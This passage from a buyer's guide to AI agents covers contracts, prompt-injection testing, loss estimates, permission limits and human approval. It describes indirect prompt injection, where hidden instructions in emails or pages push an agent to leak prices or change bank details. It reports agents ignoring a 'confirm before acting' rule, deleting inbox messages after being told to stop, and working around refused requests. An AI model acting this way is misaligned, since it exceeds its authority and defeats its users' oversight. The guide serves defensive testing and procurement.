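Access to confidential test reports is getting easier to negotiate. ThoughtRiver counts audit rights and transparency among the terms becoming standard. But the wording needs care. GSA's June draft entitled the government to "existing commercial documentation", which would give a buyer nothing if the vendor had never written a report. It also exempted trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A buyer should name the reports it wants in the contract, limit redactions to working attacks and other customers' data, and get permission to show the reports to its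 auditors and insurers.

Liability is likely to be the hardest term to change. Common Paper, which publishes standard contracts, found that 96% of software subscription agreements cap most claims at the fees paid. Under that cap, if a company pays $60,000 for a purchasing assistant and a hijacking costs it a $2 million contract, it could recover at most $60,000, or 3% of the loss.

Buyers can ask for a liability cap that rises with what the agent can do. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* proposes tying liability to factors including how much control the AI has. By that logic, an agent that can send payments should carry a higher cap than one that only drafts emails. According to an article in the National Law Review, some vendors are likely to refuse to cover losses from inaccurate outputs, and buyers can use that refusal as leverage to get human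 approval of the agent's actions or better error detection. These safeguards may serve a small buyer better than coverage, because approval before a payment can prevent a loss that the vendor would never fully repay.

### What public buyers, banks and insurers require

GSA's experience suggests how much a large customer can get from vendors. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have barred an AI system from refusing government requests because of the vendor's own policies, but GSA dropped that by June. After more than 75 comments over the summer, it also limited a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order when the government terminates for cause. It kept the right to test and the seven-day notice. GSA had to settle for "reasonable efforts" on access to new models, so a company with 40 employees is unlikely to get a guarantee.

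Other public rules apply to AI agents less directly. The British government's procurement note on AI, first issued in 2024, includes optional questions that departments can ask suppliers about whether they use AI in their bids and services, but none about how often attacks succeed. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm rights to inspect and audit that supplier. A bank can use those rights to ask for red-teaming results, even though the act wasn't written for AI agents. A vendor that already sells to banks will find it hard to tell other customers that audits are impossible.

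Most evidence about private buyers comes from law firms and companies that sell contract services, so it shows which terms buyers and vendors dispute more reliably than how often buyers win. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to outcomes. Vendors are resisting some of these, though the firm thinks the balance is slowly shifting.

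Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* describes insurers as increasingly limiting or excluding cover for AI-related losses, and questions the value of a vendor's promise to pay without insurance behind it. Such a promise from a small vendor may be worth very little. Before giving an agent access to payments, a buyer should ask to see the vendor's policy and check both that policy and its own for exclusions that mention AI. An AIUC-1 certificate may help in discussions about cover, especially with the test report attached.

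## Testing an agent before deployment and deciding whether to buy

The test results in a contract's annex come from the vendor's setup. The buyer will use its own instructions, tools and data, so it needs to test the agent in that setup. It then has to combine the result with rough guesses about attackers to decide whether to go ahead.

### Why a vendor's rate does not carry over

A published attack success rate can mislead a buyer who changes one setting. In the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with the automatic reviewer on and 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode.

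Instructions and tool descriptions matter too. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) ran three models through 10,000 turns of healthcare and finance tasks full of traps, in a poor setup and a good one. The good setup had clearer instructions, better reference material, more precise tool descriptions and stronger guardrails. The strongest model failed in 48.98% of turns in the poor setup and 0.84% in the good one. A weaker model failed in 0.54% of turns in the good setup. Bousetouane's company makes the testing tool, and the setups differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which changes helped. Still, the gap between setups is far larger than most differences between vendors.

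The format in which an agent receives a web page affects how often it follows instructions hidden there. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) tested 13 models on summarizing pages with hidden instructions. When the models received plain text, the highest rate was 8%, among the smaller models. When the format preserved the page's structure, rates were between 0.2% and 1.1%. A buyer rarely knows which format its vendor's software uses.

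### A test that a mid-sized company can run

Suppose a company wants to test the purchasing assistant from earlier sections, which reads supplier emails and contracts and sends mail. The company should first choose a few serious harms to test for, such as sending contract prices to an outsider, changing a supplier's bank details, or deleting records. Before running the test, it should write down what would count as a failure for each one.

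Next, the company builds a copy of the assistant's working environment, with the same instructions, tools and permissions but invented suppliers, contracts and accounts. Outgoing mail goes to a mailbox that the testers control. Each invented contract can contain a unique price, so the testers can detect a leak by searching the mailbox for those prices.

The test scenarios should come from the company's own work. A buyer can ask the purchasing team for ten common tasks, such as comparing quotes or following up on a late delivery, and write five versions of each, changing the documents and where the instruction is hidden. The buyer should also include some tasks with no attack, to count how often the agent finishes the job and how often safeguards block legitimate work. A few of these should make ordinary mistakes easy, for example by including two suppliers with nearly identical names.

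Testing the agent against a list of known attacks is an inexpensive way to start. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected from the web, so a short list can cover most attacks of that kind. It won't cover attacks written for a particular company. To test for those, the buyer can hire a tester for a few days to attack a handful of the scenarios, revising each attempt after seeing the agent's response. The buyer should report these results separately, because a good tester targets weak spots and the resulting rate won't describe the other scenarios.

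The company should run every test with safeguards on and, if the vendor allows it, again with them off, because safeguards help more in some settings than in others. With Claude Opus 4.8, they stopped nearly every browser attack, but Anthropic found that they made no significant difference in computer use once the attacker had 200 attempts.

### How many scenarios are enough

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a buyer needs 299 independent trials in which no attack succeeds. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1% would have just under a 5% chance of resisting all 299. Repeating one scenario 299 times doesn't count, because those trials aren't independent. The table gives the number of different scenarios needed if some attacks succeed, and the highest attack success rate that 50 scenarios can't rule out.

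| Failures seen | Upper limit from 50 scenarios | Scenarios needed to show a rate below 5% | Scenarios needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 12.1% | 124 | 628 |

The confidence level holds only if the buyer fixes the number of scenarios in advance, rather than adding more until the result looks good enough. Fifty scenarios built from ten tasks resemble each other, so the real limit is somewhat higher than 5.8%.

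A 50-scenario test is much better at identifying a bad agent than at confirming that an agent is good. An agent that fails 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of passing every scenario. One that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance, and if it passes, the result won't distinguish it from a nearly perfect agent.

A buyer that demands 299 clean results will often reject agents that meet its limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would fail at least once in 78% of such tests. A buyer that wants to show a rate below 1% should run more scenarios and allow a failure or two. That is too much work for most mid-sized companies, and 50 or 60 scenarios plus a hired tester is a sensible compromise.

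### What hijackings might cost

A failure rate means little to a finance director until someone expresses it in money. This example uses invented figures for the attack frequency, the losses and the agent's benefits.

The agent reads 20,000 outside documents a month, or 240,000 a year. If 1 in 10,000 carries an attack, the agent encounters 24 attacks a year. This example uses the two browser figures for Opus 4.8 as attack success rates, 0.5% with safeguards and 31.5% without. (Opus 5 has since done better on both.) At the Opus 4.8 rates, the agent would be hijacked 0.12 times a year with safeguards and 7.6 times without. If each hijacking costs $50,000, the expected annual loss is $6,000 with safeguards and $378,000 without.

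Attack frequency is the least reliable of these inputs, because hardly anyone has measured it. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found hidden instructions on 9,676 pages, about 1 in 124,000. They searched for known phrases, so the true figure is higher. But of the 15,387 injections they confirmed across all their sources, only 13 tried to extract data. Many more tried to make an AI system produce gibberish, and thousands came from site owners protecting their content. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Google and Forcepoint also found injections on real pages. Attacks could be much more common in an inbox than on the open web, since an attacker can choose the company and write to it directly.

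Attackers may also try more than once. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers given 10 attempts succeeded in 3.9% of scenarios with safeguards and 62.8% without them. The last row of this table applies those rates to 24 attackers who each send up to 10 versions and stop when one works.

| Attacks | Hijackings a year, protected agent | Expected loss | Hijackings a year, unprotected agent | Expected loss |
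|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 documents | 0.01 | $500 | 0.6 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 | $6,000 | 7.6 | $378,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | $60,000 | 76 | $3.8 million |
| 24 attackers, up to 10 tries each | 0.94 | $47,000 | 15 | $754,000 |

Repeated attempts multiply the protected agent's losses by about eight but only double the unprotected agent's, which were high from the first attempt. A buyer that pays for a more secure agent should therefore also limit retries, for example by blocking a sender after one flagged message. Without a limit, the more secure agent can lose much of its advantage. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.8, for example, 200 attempts breached more than a third of the scenarios even with safeguards on.

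The expected loss is the product of its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. But the buyer's guess could be much further off for some inputs than for others. In the table, the attack frequency varies by a factor of 124 and the success rate by a factor of 63. The loss per hijacking could vary by more than either, from a few hundred dollars for correcting a misleading summary to $2 million for a lost contract. The buyer also has more direct control over the loss per hijacking than over the other inputs.

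Expected loss can understate the risk to a small firm. If a hijacking could cost $2 million, a rate of 0.12 a year gives an expected annual loss of $240,000. But the chance of at least one hijacking in any year is about 11%, and the firm might not survive a $2 million loss.

### Limiting what the agent can do

If the buyer removes the assistant's access to contracts and lets it draft emails but not send them, a hijacking can do little more than distort a summary or a draft, which costs perhaps $500 to fix. The unprotected agent's expected loss then falls from $378,000 to $3,780. Switching to the protected agent with full permissions would leave an expected loss of $6,000, so in this example limiting permissions reduces the loss more than changing vendor does.

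Limiting permissions also protects the company better against unexpected attacks. If someone found an attack that worked every time, 24 attacks a year would cost the company $1.2 million with the protected agent that has full permissions, compared with $12,000 with the agent that has limited permissions, whichever vendor supplied it.

Limiting the agent's permissions makes it less convenient. Suppose the agent saves $200,000 a year with full permissions but $150,000 with limits, because staff have to send the emails themselves. The limits are worth the lost $50,000 only if the buyer would otherwise expect more than about one hijacking a year. The protected agent would be hijacked much less often than that at 24 attacks a year, but more often if 1 in 1,000 documents carries an attack. A buyer that doesn't know how often it will be attacked should start with the limits and relax them once it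 has some evidence.

Limits on an agent can be partial. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an agent receive email only from trusted senders or send it only to approved recipients. It also describes a "logged out" mode, in which an agent browses without the user's credentials, and permissions that last for only one task. Google restricts the agent in Chrome to sites relevant to the task and uses a separate model, isolated from untrusted content, to check the agent's actions. Sandboxing an agent is safer, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability.

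The software must enforce the limits on an agent, since the agent may disregard a written instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

### Where approval fails

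Many buyers would rather keep the agent's permissions and have someone approve each risky action. How much this saves depends on how often that person refuses dangerous ones. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. At that rate, approval would reduce the unprotected agent's expected loss from $378,000 to about $327,000.

Yan's participants did better, but still not well. Yan had 113 Americans who didn't work in software each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven. If staff let through the same share of hijacked emails, the expected loss would be about $152,000. The comparison is rough because some of the overreaching actions looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.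 But about a third also let the agent read private messages.

Another group in the study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who reviewed each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. A company can have an administrator set a few firm prohibitions so that employees don't have to make those decisions in the middle of a task.

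People make poor approval decisions partly because they see too many requests with too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Approving a routine-looking command to run a setup script, for example, authorizes whatever code is in the script.

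Even a careful reviewer sometimes can't tell whether an action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Copying a file to a shared folder looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent gave a supplier access to that folder an hour earlier. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued by another route.

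Approval is likely to work better when users are asked about only a few important decisions and each request describes the consequences. "Send 14 contracts to an address we have never used" is easier to judge than the name of a tool. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may dislike many of the plans, but they seem to read them. Administrators should also lock the setting that lets users bypass permission checks, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with those checks bypassed.

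### Four possible decisions

Before looking at the results, the buyer should decide what attack success rate it would accept. There is no standard threshold. After Anthropic reduced its browser extension's attack success rate to about 1%, it wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk". A buyer can calculate its own threshold. If it can tolerate one hijacking in ten years and expects 24 attacks a year, the success rate has to be below 0.42%. Showing that would take about 720 different scenarios without a failure. Few mid-sized companies could run such a test, so if a single hijacking would be very expensive, they will have to rely on limits on what the agent can do.

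| Decision | When it makes sense | For the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | The agent passed, and the company could bear the loss even if a new attack worked every time | It summarizes emails that contain nothing confidential |
| Buy with limits | The agent is useful, but a hijacking with full permissions would cost too much | It drafts replies, and staff send them |
| Pilot | The evidence is thin, and mistakes would be cheap and reversible | It handles one product category for three months |
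| Refuse | The agent caused a serious harm in the test and no practical limit prevents it, or the vendor won't allow a test | It needs payment access and changed a supplier's bank details |

A pilot can't replace the test. In three months, the assistant in the example would read 60,000 documents, of which about six would contain attacks. At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance that any of them would work is 3%, so a pilot without incidents is weak evidence that the agent resists attacks. A pilot is better for learning whether the agent is useful and how often attacks arrive. If reliable checks found no attacks in 60,000 documents, the true frequency would probably be below 1 in 20,000. The buyer can also put harmless test attacks among the real emails, where the agent is less likely to recognize them as a test.

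Companies with many agents may want a formal deployment gate, a fixed set of conditions that every agent must meet before release. Bousetouane proposes one that scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its setup, compliance and governance. The overall score is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, so one low score pulls it down more than it would pull down an ordinary average. An agent needs 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". Certain defects, such as a critical safety failure, keep the score below 65 however good everything else is. Missing evidence also prevents release.

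Bousetouane tested the index on 12 setups, eight of which later failed a separate set of traps. The index ranked the failing setups below the passing ones almost perfectly. But the experiment is too small to show that the formula is better than a simple average, and it didn't really test the hard blocks, because every blocked setup had already scored below 65.

One result is a good reason not to rely on the total score. A healthcare agent built on the weakest model scored 52 for behaviour but 92 or 93 for everything else. Good paperwork raised its overall score to 80, "ready with caveats", but the agent then failed the separate traps. Buyers would do better to adopt this proposal's hard blocks and its rule on missing evidence, and set a separate minimum score for behaviour.

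*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends matching the measures in a gate to the type of deployment. It also recommends counting events during the test, including broken rules and gaps in the log. For example, a test that checked only outgoing mail would miss an agent that opened the contracts folder without permission but sent nothing.

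### After the purchase

A test result applies to one version of the agent. The buyer should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, safeguards or instructions, and whenever the buyer connects a new tool or data source. A newer model can be less safe in some uses. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the success rate of single attacks without safeguards fell from 40.0% to 31.5% in the browser but rose from 0.46% to 7.14% in computer use. A company that upgraded because of the browser result could have made attacks on its desktop agent about 15 times as likely to succeed.

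Each retest should include the old scenarios, to detect a decline, and some new ones, in case the vendor has fixed only the failures it was told about. A single new failure may be due to chance. If an agent's true failure rate is still 1%, it has about a 9% chance of failing at least twice in 50 scenarios, but only a 1.4% chance of failing at least three times. Three failures are therefore a good reason to suspend the upgrade and investigate.

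Logs should record which documents the agent read, which tools it used, who approved what, and which model and safeguards were running. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration. The agent should not be able to edit them. But nobody will read every line, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It suggests highlighting important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent used. Logs also let the buyer replace the invented attack frequency with an observed one.

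When something goes wrong, the company should first cut off the agent's access and save the document that caused the problem. It can then search the logs for other agents that read the same text, clear any memory the agent kept, and replay the incident in the test environment. If the attack works there, it becomes a new scenario for every later test. The company should treat near misses the same way, because an attack that a safeguard blocks today may get through after the next update.

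Before deployment, the buyer should also write down what would make it withdraw the agent, because once the agent is in use, people will depend on it and find reasons to keep it. For the purchasing assistant, the conditions might be any hijacking that exposes a contract, three failures in a retest, a safeguard that was off without anyone noticing, or a model change that the vendor didn't announce. One named person should have the authority to switch the agent off without a meeting, and should practise doing it while the purchasing team still remembers how to work without the agent.
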